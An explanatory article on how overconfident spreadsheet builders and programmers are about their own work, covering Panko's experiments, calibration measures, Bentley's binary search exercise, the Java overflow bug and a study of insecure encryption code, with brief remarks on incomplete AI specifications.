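# Overconfidence of spreadsheet and program authors about the correctness of their own work

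## What it means to be overconfident about one's own work

Overconfidence about one's own work is the tendency to think it has fewer errors than it does. Psychologists have mostly studied overconfidence with quiz questions. A smaller line of research, dating to the 1980s, looks at people who build spreadsheets and write programs, where one wrong or missing formula can make a result wrong without any visible sign. The same question arises for people who specify exactly what an AI system should do, since they too must judge when they have written enough.

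An example of such a misjudgment comes from Panko (2003), *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, in which business students received a word problem about a bid for building a wall. The wall is 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick, and the customer can choose lava rock at $3 per cubic foot or brick at $2. Two workers need three eight-hour days to build it, and each earns $10 an hour. Fringe benefits add 20% to the wages, and the bidder adds 30% to the total cost as profit.

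Suppose an author works through the lava rock option. The 240 cubic feet of rock cost $720, the 48 hours of labour cost $480, and with profit added the bid comes to $1,560. She checks her formulas, finds no mistakes and is sure of the result. But she forgot the fringe benefits, so her firm would charge $124.80 less than the correct bid of $1,684.80. This is an *omission error*, in which the author leaves out something the task required. Every formula does what she intended, so rereading the formulas probably won't help her unless she also rereads the problem.

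### Overestimation and overplacement

The word "overconfidence" covers several mistakes, which researchers measure differently. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, illustrate them with quizzes. A student who believes he got five of ten questions right when he got three has overestimated his score. A student who thinks her score is the best in the class when half the class did better has overplaced it. For finished work, *overestimation* means thinking one's work is better than it is, and *overplacement* means wrongly thinking it is better than other people's.

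An author can overestimate her work without overplacing it. If 70% of all spreadsheets for some task contain an error, an author who puts the chance of an error at 30% for her own spreadsheet and 20% for a colleague's overestimates her work but ranks it below the colleague's. An experimenter who wants to measure both overestimation and overplacement therefore has to ask two questions. Panko asked his students to estimate the chance that they had made an error themselves and the percentage of other students who had made one. One student's pair of answers proves little about overplacement, because he may really be more careful than the rest. But the members of a group cannot on average make fewer errors than the group's average, so if they give a lower figure for themselves than for the others, the group as a whole overplaces its work.

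Moore and Healy also describe a third form, overprecision, which is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. They point out that it merges with overestimation when the question concerns a single item that is either right or wrong, because a person who is too sure of having got the item right makes both mistakes. Whether a spreadsheet contains an error is much the same kind of question, so research on finished work rarely treats overprecision separately.

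### The calibration gap and resolution

An author's *stated error probability* is the author's estimate, from 0% to 100%, of the chance that they made at least one error in the finished work. Because a single wrong cell counts as an error in the whole spreadsheet, an author may rightly trust almost every cell of a long spreadsheet and still have reason to state a high probability.

A single outcome cannot show that an author's stated probability of error was wrong, because an author who says 10% and turns out to have made an error may have been unlucky. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, therefore defines calibration over the long run. A person is calibrated if, among all the statements to which he assigns a probability of 80%, 80% are true. By this standard, one in ten of the works with a stated error probability of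 10% should contain an error.

An author in an experiment may build only one or two spreadsheets, too few to show a long-run error rate, so researchers compare averages across authors. The *calibration gap* is the share of works that contain an error minus the average probability of error the authors stated. A positive gap means that the group overestimates how often its work is correct. Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989) call this quantity bias in *Probability Judgment Accuracy* and compute it equivalently as mean confidence minus the proportion correct.

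In a hypothetical group of ten authors, five estimate a 10% chance that their own work contains an error, and five estimate 30%. Seven of the ten works turn out to contain errors, including four of the five by the more confident authors.

| Stated error probability | Works | Works with an error | Share with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 30% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| All ten (mean 20%) | 10 | 7 | 70% |

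The mean stated error probability is 20% and the share of works with an error is 70%, so the calibration gap is 50 points.

The gap measures the general level of confidence. Researchers use a separate measure, *resolution*, for how far confidence differs between right and wrong work. In the example, the seven authors whose work contained an error had put the chance of one at 18.6% on average, and the three whose work was clean had put it at 23.3%, so the group with faulty work was more confident. If a manager had time to check five spreadsheets and picked the five whose authors were least sure, the manager would catch three of the faulty ones and miss four.

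Ten works, however, are too few to establish resolution. If one of the four errors in the top row belonged in the bottom row, higher confidence would instead go with a lower error rate, while the gap would stay at 50 points. In general, an experiment needs far more works to establish resolution than to establish a gap of this size.

People can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If all ten authors had stated 70%, the gap would be zero, but nobody could tell from their answers which works to trust. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give a contrived example of the opposite case. A person is 90% sure of every answer she gets right and 80% sure of every answer she gets wrong, and she is right 60% of the time. Her mean confidence is 86%, which is 26 points too high, yet anyone who knew this pattern could perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones.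 A gap of zero can also hide individual errors. Yates and colleagues note that if half a group is 15 points too confident and the other half is 15 points too doubtful, the average gap is zero even though every individual's confidence is wrong.

Terms vary between publications. Yates and colleagues call the difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers the "slope", while *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* calls it "discrimination" and uses "resolution" for a correlation. An older statistic, also named resolution, ignores whether confidence is higher for right or wrong answers. The ten authors would get a little credit by that statistic, because a reader could gain some information from their answers by reversing them. But somebody deciding which work to check needs to know the direction of the difference.

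The Brier score combines the level of confidence and its resolution in a single number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability of an error and what happened (1 for an error, 0 for none), so lower is better. The ten authors score 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 that a person who knew nothing would get by saying 50% every time.

### Rating scales and stated probabilities

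Many studies ask authors to rate their confidence on a scale, often with five or seven points, rather than to give a probability. In an early spreadsheet experiment, "quite confident" was four on a five-point scale, and Panko objects that a four may express only moderate confidence.

A calibration gap is the difference between how often people expect to be right and how often they are, so it cannot be calculated from a rating of "quite confident" and an error rate of 70%. Converting the rating to a percentage first does not help much. A four on a scale of one to five could be read as 80%, because it is four out of five, or as 75%, because it lies three quarters of the way up the scale, and nothing shows that the person who chose it had either figure in mind. Fleming and Lau make the same point about confidence research in general. They argue that a rating of "4" means little outside its own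 experiment, whereas a probability of 0.7 can be compared with how often the person is right.

Ratings can still be used to measure resolution, which only requires comparing the ratings people give when they are right with those they give when they are wrong. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people can judge written rules for a robot, and measured confidence on a scale from "very unconfident" to "very confident". These ratings can be compared in this way, but they cannot be used to calculate a calibration gap in percentage points. Measuring one person's resolution also requires repeated judgments. Fleming and Lau argue that with only one overall rating from a person, a researcher cannot tell a general habit of rating oneself highly from a real inability to tell good performance from bad.

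Stated probabilities are also hard to interpret. Panko asked for the chance of an error and left open whether authors would give matching answers if asked for the chance that the spreadsheet was correct. Timing matters too. In his second experiment, he asked students both before and after they built their spreadsheets, so their first answers were forecasts rather than judgments of finished work.

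### The need for a known answer

Both measures require knowing whether each spreadsheet or program contains an error. Researchers use laboratory tasks largely because they make this possible to check. The wall problem has one right bid for each material, and Panko counted a spreadsheet as correct only if its bottom line matched a standard solution. This method is crude because a one-dollar error counts the same as a thousand-dollar error, and a spreadsheet with two errors that cancel out counts as correct. He considered counting errors instead but decided against it, partly because some spreadsheets were so far from what the task required that their errors could not be counted.

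An experimenter also has to make sure that errors come from building the spreadsheet and not from ignorance of the subject. Panko (1996) explains in *Hitting the Wall* that the wall problem was meant to be simple and require no special knowledge, to address the worry that earlier tasks had been too hard or too technical.

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely have a correct version of, say, a company's budget model to compare with the real one. An auditor can report the errors he finds, but he does not know how many he missed, so his count will tend to be too low. Even then, the count can't be compared with the author's confidence unless someone asked the author before the audit how likely the model was to be correct. Much of the evidence therefore comes from laboratory experiments, although the participants are often students, the spreadsheets are small and no firm loses money when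 there is an error.

When a study gives many people the same task, a misleading task can make them look more overconfident than they are. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that a study with only a few questions may include "deceptive" ones, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, which most people get wrong. A badly worded sentence in a word problem could have the same effect, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would then be partly due to the wording. People also tend to look more overconfident on hard tasks than on easy ones, for reasons that may be partly statistical.

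Judging how well people check their work also requires a known answer. A *self-check* is an author's search for errors in their own finished work. One method is *inspection*, reading a spreadsheet or program systematically for errors without running it. The *yield* of a check is the share of the errors present that it finds. If a spreadsheet contains four errors and its author finds three, the yield is 75% and the spreadsheet is still wrong. The author can't calculate the yield because she knows only about the three errors she found.

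### Specifications and completeness

A *formal specification* states what a system must and must not do, in a language with exact rules of meaning. One such language, signal temporal logic, adds time to ordinary logic through the operators "always", "eventually" and "until", each with a time interval, as *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) sets out. For a robot instructed to "reach the flag and avoid the guards", a specification might require that the robot eventually be at the flag, within 60 seconds, and that it always be at least one metre from every guard during those 60 seconds. A computer can check any recorded path against these two requirements without human judgment.

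In the capture-the-flag game that Siu and colleagues used, the robot would also have to bring the flag back to the home area. If it walked to the flag, avoided the guards and stayed there, it would satisfy both clauses but not win. Both clauses are correct, but a third is missing, much as the fringe benefits were missing from the bid for the wall.

A specification has *completeness* if it rules out every behaviour its author would reject. Siu and colleagues use a closely related standard, counting a specification as valid only if every plan that satisfies it wins the game. The two standards differ only when no plan can satisfy the specification, for example because it requires the robot to reach the flag and never to go near it. Such a specification is complete in the strict sense because it rules out all behaviour, but it is useless, and Siu and colleagues count it as invalid. *Validation*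 is judging whether a specification matches what its author or user wants.

Specifications are one kind of *formal AI objective*, a term that also covers reward functions and automatic graders. A machine uses these objectives to train, steer or score an AI system. An automatic grader is a program that marks a system's output. A reward function is a rule that turns behaviour into a number, and training adjusts the system to raise that number. A reward function that gives one point for reaching the flag and takes one away for each touch by a guard leaves out the journey home, just as the two clauses do.

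An author can hold two different beliefs about her work: that what she wrote is right, and that she wrote everything needed. She can check the first by going through the text clause by clause. The second is about every behaviour that would satisfy the text, including those she has never imagined. Even a long series of good examples does not prove the second belief, since a single bad example would refute it.

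In the wall problem, a question about errors covers both beliefs, and the problem text lists everything the bid must contain. People who write AI objectives seldom have such a list. Their standard is what they would reject if they saw it, and they may discover that only when the system does it. A known answer is therefore much harder to get. Siu and colleagues had one because the rules of the game determine who wins, but their participants were reading specifications that other people had prepared. No study appears to have asked people who write formal AI objectives how likely their own objective is to be complete and then scored their answers, so any estimate of their calibration gap must be inferred from other groups.

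## Experiments in which people build a spreadsheet and then judge it

The clearest measurements of overconfidence about finished spreadsheets come from Panko, who asked students to estimate the probability that their spreadsheets contained errors. An earlier experiment with experienced users recorded only confidence ratings.

### Nine experienced users

According to Panko's summary of Brown and Gould's *An Experimental Study of People Creating Spreadsheets* (1987), nine highly experienced spreadsheet users each built three spreadsheets from word problems. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 63% contained errors, and all nine users made at least one. Yet when asked how confident they were in the accuracy of their spreadsheets, the users answered "quite confident" on average.

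Other accounts of the same experiment put the share of faulty spreadsheets at 44%. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, attributes the difference to omission errors, which only the higher figure includes. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 12 had errors in what the user had entered, and another five were wrong only because something was missing.

The nine users look more overconfident if 63% of their spreadsheets are counted as wrong than if 44% are. At 44%, most of the spreadsheets were right, and "quite confident" seems only a little too strong. The 63% figure is better for judging confidence in a finished spreadsheet, because an omission also makes the result wrong. But the users may have been thinking mainly of the formulas in front of them when they rated their confidence, and the 44% figure is better for judging confidence in those.

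The users gave ratings rather than probabilities, so a calibration gap cannot be calculated from either figure. An average rating also cannot show whether they trusted their correct spreadsheets more than their faulty ones.

### Students who worked alone

Panko designed his first experiment to find out whether people who report high confidence really think an error is unlikely. He recruited 80 third- and fourth-year business students majoring in management information systems. All had taken one course that taught spreadsheets and another that used them extensively. He excluded accounting and finance students, who would have had specialist knowledge of the task. He randomly assigned 35 students to work alone and 45 to work in groups of three, with one computer per group.

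The students had to build a two-year pro forma income statement (a forecast of revenue, costs and profit) for a firm that sells microwave slow cookers to restaurants. In the first year the firm sells 3,000 cookers at $200 each, and each cooker costs $40 in materials and $25 in labour. The owner draws $80,000, a manager earns $60,000, three salespeople earn $30,000 each on average, and the factory rent is $3,000 a month. Income tax is 25%. The price, unit costs, sales salaries and number sold change in the second year.

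On a plain reading, the firm's net income in the first year is $104,250. A student who enters one month's rent as the whole year's rent gets $129,000, which doesn't look wrong.

Panko adapted the task from an earlier one, rewording it to avoid confusion and removing a part about a capital purchase that most students had been unable to do. These changes make it less likely that something tricky in the problem caused the errors, although an experiment with a single task cannot rule that out.

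When they had finished, the students estimated the probability that they, or their group, had made an error.

| | Alone | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 35 | 15 |
| People who gave an estimate | 35 | 45 |
| Mean stated error probability | 18% | 13% |
| Median stated error probability | 10% | 5% |
| Share of spreadsheets with an error | 86% | 27% |
| Calibration gap | 68 points | 14 points |

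Students who worked alone estimated the chance of an error in their spreadsheet at 18% on average, but 30 of the 35 spreadsheets (86%) contained one. This 68-point gap is too large to put down to an unlucky sample. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate on this task runs from about 71% to 94%, and even the lower end is more than 50 points above the students' average estimate.

The wording of the question probably did not inflate the gap either. Panko asked about errors made "when building the spreadsheet", so a student who had mistyped a number and corrected it could reasonably have answered that an error was certain. Students who read the question that way would have given higher estimates, which would have narrowed the gap.

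Most of the students were even more confident than the average suggests. Their median estimate of the chance that they had made an error was 10%, so at least 18 of the 35 students gave 10% or less. Only five of the 35 spreadsheets were correct, so even if all five came from this group, at least 72% of the group (13 of 18) had made an error.

Similar arithmetic limits how well the students' doubts can have distinguished faulty spreadsheets from correct ones. Panko does not give separate averages for the two groups, so nobody can calculate the resolution of the students' estimates. In the most favourable case, all five students with a correct spreadsheet would have put their chance of error at 0%. The other 30 would then have averaged 21%, which means that students who had made an error would still have thought, on average, that there was about a four-in-five chance they had not.

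Panko also points out that every student who worked alone estimated the chance of error at below 86%. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it sounds, because a student who estimated an 80% chance would count as overconfident by that test even though she knew her spreadsheet was probably wrong.

Many students remained confident after the experiment. When Panko debriefed one class, the data amazed the students. He then asked those who had worked alone to raise their hands if they thought they were among the 18% who had done the task correctly, and well over half did. The 18% is evidently a slip, since an error rate of 86% leaves 14% correct, and 18% was the mean stated error probability. Panko (2000), in *Spreadsheet Errors*, gives the figure as 14% in the same story.

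By then the students knew how rarely anyone had succeeded, so a student with no other information about her own spreadsheet should have put her chance of being right at about one in seven. Panko gives no exact count of the students who raised their hands, and some of them may have had good reason to. But unless this class had done far better than the rest of the sample, most of them had made an error. Knowing the error rate for the task evidently did not persuade them that it applied to their own work.

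### Students who worked in groups

The groups of three estimated their error rate more accurately than students who worked alone, with a gap of 14 points instead of 68. The gap was smaller because the groups' actual error rate was 59 points lower. Their stated error probability was also lower, at 13% instead of 18%. Had it stayed at 18%, the gap would have been 9 points. Panko writes that the groups' better calibration came more from better performance than from reduced confidence, but by his own figures their confidence did not fall at all.

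The groups may therefore have been no better at judging their work. People in both conditions gave low estimates, which happened to be more accurate for the groups.

Even the remaining 14-point gap is uncertain. The 45 people who gave estimates were judging only 15 spreadsheets, four of which contained an error. A 95% confidence interval for that error rate runs from about 11% to 52%, which includes the groups' average estimate of 13%. Panko reports the groups' overconfidence as highly significant, but his test, which he calls "standard but imperfect", checks whether the observed error rate lies within the confidence interval of the average estimate. It treats the observed 27% as exact, although one more or one fewer faulty spreadsheet would have changed it by almost 7 points. The experiment gives strong evidence of overconfidence in people who work alone but only weak evidence of it in groups.

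How much groups reduce errors also seems to vary. In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, Panko and Halverson (1996) had 132 business students build an income statement alone, in pairs or in groups of four. Errors appeared in 79% of the individuals' spreadsheets, 78% of the pairs' and 64% of the groups'. If the groups of four had been as confident as Panko's groups of three, their calibration gap would have been about 50 points.

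The difference between the two experiments is hard to explain. Panko and Halverson's students worked on the earlier version of the task, which included the capital purchase, and a group cannot avoid an error if none of its members knows how to do that part. But students who worked alone did no better on the simplified version, where 86% made an error. The low error rate of the groups of three may be partly due to chance, since there were only 15 groups.

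Panko and Halverson also found that groups were very good at eliminating omission errors, presumably because one member remembers what another has forgotten. Groups also did well on what Panko and Halverson call "Eureka" errors, mistakes in logic that are easy to prove once somebody points them out. They did less well on "Cassandra" errors, which one member may notice but cannot easily demonstrate to the others. Typing and pointing errors often went unnoticed because they happened quickly, while the other members were looking away.

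Panko and Halverson (2001), in *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development*, found that groups of three made 78% fewer errors than individuals. This appears to be the same experiment for which Panko elsewhere reports cell error rates of 4.6% for individuals and 1.0% for groups, also a 78% difference. According to Panko, 45% of the errors in that experiment were errors of logic, 23% were mechanical slips such as pointing a formula at the wrong cell, and 31% were omissions, which left no faulty formula or number on the screen for an author to notice.

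In the 2001 paper, the groups that worked together most smoothly, and whose members were most satisfied with their teamwork, were significantly more likely to make errors than the other groups. A member who took smooth teamwork as a sign that the spreadsheet was right would have been misled. The finding is about satisfaction with teamwork rather than confidence in the result, so it does not show that the satisfied groups gave lower error estimates.

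### Other measurements of confidence

Several publications describe Panko's first experiment, so counting each as a separate study would overstate the evidence. In his 2000 paper, Panko credits the confidence figures to himself and Featherman, and the matching error rates to himself and Halverson. He describes the experiment again in a later book chapter, *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*.

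Panko cites his earlier experiment with Halverson, in which people worked in pairs and groups of four, as another case of high confidence in spreadsheets, but he gives no figure. Panko and Halverson's 1996 paper reports error rates but no confidence ratings, so the experiment cannot confirm the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

Panko's second experiment offers better support, although its main purpose was to test a warning. Students who received no warning and built an income statement that included the capital purchase estimated afterwards, on average, a 30% chance that they had made an error. In fact, 85% of them had made one. This gap of 55 percentage points differs in size from the gap in the other sample, but in both samples the students expected far fewer errors than they had made.

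Raković, Sakal and Vuković (2019) later repeated part of this work with a different question in *Improvement of Spreadsheet Quality through Reduction of End-User Overconfidence*. Students at two sites of the University of Novi Sad, in Serbia, built a spreadsheet for the wall problem. Those at one site later heard a lecture on spreadsheet errors, and those at the other served as a control group. Before the lecture, 69% of the spreadsheets at one site and 67% at the other gave wrong results. Students at both sites rated the accuracy of their own spreadsheets at 79% on average.

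The difference between the two figures is not a calibration gap, because Raković and colleagues asked students to rate how accurate their work was, from 0% ("completely inaccurate") to 100% ("completely accurate"), rather than how likely it was to contain an error. A student who believed that one of her ten formulas was wrong could have answered 90% and still been certain that the spreadsheet contained an error. Judging by their ratings, students thought well of their work when most of it was wrong.

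The control group built the same spreadsheet twice without a lecture in between. The first time, 16 of the 24 students got it wrong, and the second time 15 did. Their average rating of their own accuracy rose from 79% to 87.5%. The group is small and the rise could be chance, but it is what one would expect if practice made people feel more competent without making them much more accurate.

Raković and colleagues also describe a 2014 study by Raković in which most people who built spreadsheets either underestimated the number of errors in them or were unaware that there were any. An estimate of the number of errors avoids the ambiguity of an accuracy rating, because the right answer is a definite number, but it does not show how sure people were. Someone who answers "none" may be certain, or may only think that none is the most likely number.

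In the doctoral thesis *Self-efficacy, confidence, and overconfidence as contributing factors to spreadsheet development errors*, Takaki (2005) of the University of Hawaii examined whether all confident people are equally error-prone. Self-efficacy is a person's belief in their ability to do a certain kind of task. Takaki concluded that, among highly confident people, those with high self-efficacy made fewer errors than those with low self-efficacy.

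This result suggests that when two people are equally sure of a spreadsheet, the one who generally trusts her own ability may have better grounds for her confidence. Asking them only how sure they are of that spreadsheet would not reveal the difference. But both groups were highly confident, so the comparison does not show whether either group's confidence was justified. Takaki also had some participants think aloud as they worked and saw them do very little testing.

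### Limits of the samples and the designs

Most of these figures come from students, who may differ from experienced authors in how many errors they make and how many they expect. When Panko and Halverson gave their income statement to 49 MBA students, 57% of the spreadsheets contained an error, compared with 79% for undergraduates who worked alone. Among the MBA students, experience made little difference. The 16 who had more than 250 hours of spreadsheet work, and 630 hours on average, made errors in 56% of their spreadsheets. Panko (2016) argues from research in other fields that inexperienced people rarely make more than about twice as many errors as experienced ones.

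Findings about confidence are harder to generalize from students to professionals. Suppose experienced authors had an error rate of 43%, half that of Panko's students who worked alone. If they still put the chance of an error at 18%, they would underestimate it by 25 percentage points. If years of apparently successful work had lowered their estimate to 5%, the gap would be 38 points, and if experience had taught them to say 40%, it would be only 3. Brown and Gould's nine users are the only clearly experienced group in these experiments whose confidence was recorded, and their ratings don't show which of these cases is closest to the truth.

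The students also had little reason to be accurate. Panko gave them extra credit for taking part, and he describes no reward for a correct spreadsheet or for an accurate estimate of the chance that it was correct. People with money or a reputation at risk might check more carefully and make fewer errors. They might also think harder about their estimates, or the extra checking might make them more confident. None of these experiments varied the stakes, so they cannot show which effect would be larger.

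Lack of time is a less likely explanation for the errors. Raković and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Panko had some students build the wall spreadsheet at home and others in a classroom. Errors appeared in 38% of the home spreadsheets and 30% of the classroom ones.

Participants worked from a written problem that listed what belonged in the spreadsheet. People who build a real budget have no such list, so in that respect the experiments were easier than ordinary work. None of the participants wrote a formal AI objective, so the 68-point gap does not measure how far people misjudge the completeness of AI objectives they write. All the experiments date from 2019 or earlier, before AI assistants that write formulas on request were widely used. An author who accepts a formula from an assistant is judging work that is only partly her own, and these results do not show whether she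 would trust it more or less than one she wrote.

Panko's first experiment collected only one judgment from each person, which is too few to draw an individual's calibration curve, a plot of how often a person is wrong at each level of stated probability. Only five of the students who worked alone built correct spreadsheets, so a curve that pooled their answers would mean very little. If 35 people each built 20 small spreadsheets and judged every one, an experimenter would have 700 judgments to compare with the outcomes, and could see whether each person's estimated probability of error was higher for the spreadsheets that were wrong.

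## Experiments in which programmers judge their own code

There is evidence that programmers judge their own work no better than business students judge a spreadsheet, even though programmers can run their work first and many have years of practice. The best-known evidence is a teacher's account of his own classes. A later experiment on security programming gives firmer evidence, because it compared developers' beliefs about a piece of code with an expert verdict on the same code.

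### Bentley's binary search exercise

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list. The program compares the item with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain it and repeats the step on what remains. A list of a million entries takes about 20 comparisons.

Jon Bentley, a computer scientist, set binary search as an exercise in courses for professional programmers and described the results in his book *Programming Pearls*. *Chapter 25*, part of an online programming textbook, reproduces the passage. The programmers had a couple of hours to turn a description of the method into a program, in any language or in pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). Almost all of them reported that their code was correct. They then spent 30 minutes examining it with test cases, and 90% found bugs. Bentley was not always convinced that the other 10% had written correct code. More than a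 hundred programmers took part, in several classes, and the results varied little. Another version of the passage, quoted in the blog post *The elusive Binary Search* (2010), places the courses at Bell Labs and IBM.

Bentley gives no exact figure for "almost all". If at least 90% of the programmers reported that their code was correct, then at least 80% reported this and had a bug, because at most 10% did not report it and at most 10% found no bug.

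The bugs in such a program can be very small. Suppose the variables "left" and "right" mark the first and last positions that might still hold the item. The loop must continue while left is less than or equal to right. If the programmer writes "less than" instead, the search stops one step early. In the list 1, 3, 5, the faulty program finds the 3, which is in the middle, but reports that the 1 and the 5 are missing. Someone who tests it only on the 3 will see it work. *Chapter 25* warns about this sort of mismatch between the loop's condition and how the program updates the two positions.

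Bentley's exercise is an anecdote from a good observer. He doesn't report counts for each class or say how he asked the programmers whether they had finished. A programmer who has run out of time in front of colleagues may say "it's correct" and mean only that he is done. Since pseudocode was acceptable, many of them were probably judging code they had never run, which is not how professionals normally deliver work. The 90% is therefore an error rate for first drafts. The programmers also looked for the errors themselves, so the true rate may have been higher.

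Retellings tend to omit these conditions. *Chapter 25* opens by attributing to Bentley the claim that more than 90% of programmers cannot write a correct binary search, although most of his programmers found their own bugs within half an hour and might well have fixed them. According to *The elusive Binary Search*, Reddit users who tried the exercise failed at a rate close to Bentley's, but people who choose to try it and post their results are not a representative sample of programmers.

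The result also fits poorly with Bentley's own view of coding. In his 1983 column on writing correct programs, *Programming pearls*, he argues that coding is a small part of the job and usually easy once the programmer has defined the problem and chosen the algorithm and data structure. He had supplied all three in the exercise, so the programmers only had to write the code, and they still misjudged it.

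### The overflow in Bentley's own program

In *Extra, Extra* (2006), the software engineer Joshua Bloch recalls doing this exercise as a new doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. Bentley asked the class to write a binary search, then analyzed one of the programs in front of them. Most of the students' programs were wrong. Years later, Bloch wrote the binary search in Java's standard library, and about nine years after that, a bug in it broke someone's program. The version in *Programming Pearls*, which Bentley had proved correct and then tested, contained the same bug.

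The fault is in the line that finds the middle position by computing `(low + high) / 2`. Java stores an ordinary whole number in 32 bits, and the largest one that fits is 2,147,483,647, or 2^31 − 1. If a sum goes above that limit, it wraps round to a negative number. Suppose a program searches a list of 1.5 billion entries for an item in the upper half:

| Pass | low | high | True sum | Sum as stored | Computed middle |
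|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,499,999,999 | 1,499,999,999 | 1,499,999,999 | 749,999,999 |
| 2 | 750,000,000 | 1,499,999,999 | 2,249,999,999 | −2,044,967,297 | −1,022,483,648 |

On the second pass, the program tries to read the entry at position −1,022,483,648. No such position exists, so a Java program stops with an error, and a C program may do anything. Bloch's first fix is to compute the middle as `low + (high - low) / 2`. On the second pass, this gives the correct value, 750,000,000 + 374,999,999 = 1,124,999,999, and no intermediate result exceeds the limit.

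Bentley's proof used an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass through the loop. His invariant was that if the item is anywhere in the list, it lies between the two marked positions. To show that each pass preserves the invariant, he wrote that the line computing the middle position sets it to the average of the two marked positions, rounded down. This is always true of whole numbers in mathematics, but it is true of 32-bit numbers only if the sum of the two positions fits. The proof left out that condition, so the program can fail even if the rest of the proof is correct.

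Testing was unlikely to expose the error because, as Bloch says, a list of a billion entries was inconceivable in the 1980s. By 2006 such lists were common at Google. Until then the program had behaved as proved, and the narrower claim that it was correct for any list a computer of the day could hold would have been true.

It is therefore hard to say how overconfident Bentley was, especially from a single case with no stated error probability. But the case shows that an author can check every step of an argument and still miss a premise that he never wrote down. The error resembles an omission error, except that Bentley missed a fact about the machine rather than an item in the task.

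Bloch's own article needed a correction too. His fix for C and C++ relied on adding two signed numbers and interpreting the overflowed result. He replaced it in 2008 after Antoine Trux, a Nokia engineer, pointed out that the C standard leaves such a result undefined. Bloch added, with a winking face, that now "we know that the program is correct". He also slightly misstated when the bug can appear. He says it affects lists of 2^30 entries or more, but it requires at least 2^30 + 1, because the largest possible sum in a list of exactly 2^30 entries is 2^31 − 2, which still fits.

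Bloch concludes that neither a proof nor a set of tests is enough alone, and that certainty would require testing every possible input, which is seldom feasible. A quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM illustrates how much easier it is to show that a program is wrong than to show that it is correct. The first five versions were wrong, and a single failing case was enough to show this for each. For the sixth, readers had to decide whether they could find an argument that it was correct.

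### Code that its authors thought was secure

Security is a convenient area for studying false beliefs about code, because insecure code usually works. A program that encrypts a message badly still decrypts it correctly, so its author sees nothing wrong.

Acar, Backes and colleagues, in *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs*, recruited 256 developers through the code-sharing website GitHub and asked them to write short encryption programs in Python. Over 80% had used Python for more than two years, and about three quarters programmed as at least part of their main job. About three quarters said they had no background in computer security.

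The developers imagined they were writing an app for volunteers who record problems such as water pollution and child labour in dangerous places, where somebody might confiscate and hack their devices. Acar and colleagues assigned each developer one of five cryptographic libraries (collections of ready-made encryption code) and one of two sets of tasks. The first set used symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts a message. It had two tasks, which were to create a key and store it in a password-protected file, and to encrypt and decrypt a text. The second set used asymmetric encryption, in which one key encrypts and another decrypts. It had three tasks, the last of which was to check a digital certificate, a file used to confirm the identity of a website or other party.

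Two reviewers independently graded every solution, and a third settled their disagreements. The reviewers first judged whether the code worked. If it did, they checked it against a list of security requirements and graded it insecure if it failed any of them.

After the tasks, the developers saw their own code again and rated the statement "I think I solved this task securely" on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", or answered "I don't know". Of 396 working solutions, 78 (19.7%) were insecure even though the developer had agreed or strongly agreed with the statement.

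This is much better evidence than Bentley's exercise because every program has both a recorded belief and a verdict from people who had not written the code. The 19.7% is a share of all working solutions, including the secure ones, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of the programmers who wrote insecure code were wrong about its security.

Acar and colleagues do not report what share of the insecure solutions their programmers called secure, but the counts of errors by type set an upper limit. For each combination of library and task, there were at least as many insecure solutions as solutions with the most common error. These minimums add up to 148. Programmers called 78 insecure solutions secure, so the share is at most 53%. For the rest, they were neutral, disagreed that the solution was secure, or didn't know.

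On this evidence, the developers had more doubts than Bentley's programmers, almost all of whom claimed to be right. The answer options may partly explain the difference. The developers could tick "neutral" or "I don't know", while Bentley's programmers seem to have had to choose between correct and not correct. The scenario had also warned the developers about hackers, which may have made them more cautious than they would be at work.

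Like other rating scales, this one cannot yield a calibration gap. It could show resolution, but Acar and colleagues report the ratings by library and type of encryption, not separately for secure and insecure solutions. The typical answer was "agree" in six of the ten groups. Confidence was lower for the symmetric tasks with PyCrypto, one of the least secure libraries in the experiment, as it would be if participants judged their code well. But it was also lower for the symmetric tasks with Keyczar, where 12 of the 16 working solutions were secure. It was high for the asymmetric tasks with the cryptography.io library, where security was poor.

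Developers with a security background were not clearly less likely to wrongly believe that their solution was secure. Their odds of doing so were 1.65 times those of other developers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 3.14, so the true effect could be a small reduction or a large increase. Neither the library nor the type of encryption made a significant difference, and Python experience was not retained in the final statistical model.

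Some of the errors came from examples that looked trustworthy. Eleven developers who used PyCrypto chose DES, an old and weak encryption method. Nine of them named the blog posts or forum answers they had consulted, which contained insecure code. The library's documentation discouraged DES, but the first web search results included working code that used it.

Other errors were omissions. A program that checks a certificate must confirm, among other things, who signed it, whether it belongs to the right website and whether it has expired. Only 22.4% of the developers with this task wrote a program that worked, and none of those programs was secure. With the library M2Crypto, for example, 14 solutions failed on the date check. A program that ignores the dates still accepts valid certificates, so its developer discovers the omission only by testing a certificate that the program should reject.

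A reward function or an automatic grader can have the same flaw. However, the developers in Acar and colleagues' study were judging encryption code, so their answers do not measure how much people who write formal AI objectives misjudge whether those objectives are complete.

Acar and colleagues did not define "secure" for the participants, and this and the reviewers' choice of standard affect how far the result applies to other programmers. A developer who meant only that a casual thief could not read the data could have been right by her own standard and wrong by the reviewers'. Their standard required, among other things, that a program scramble a password at least 10,000 times before using it as a key. A looser standard would have produced fewer false beliefs.

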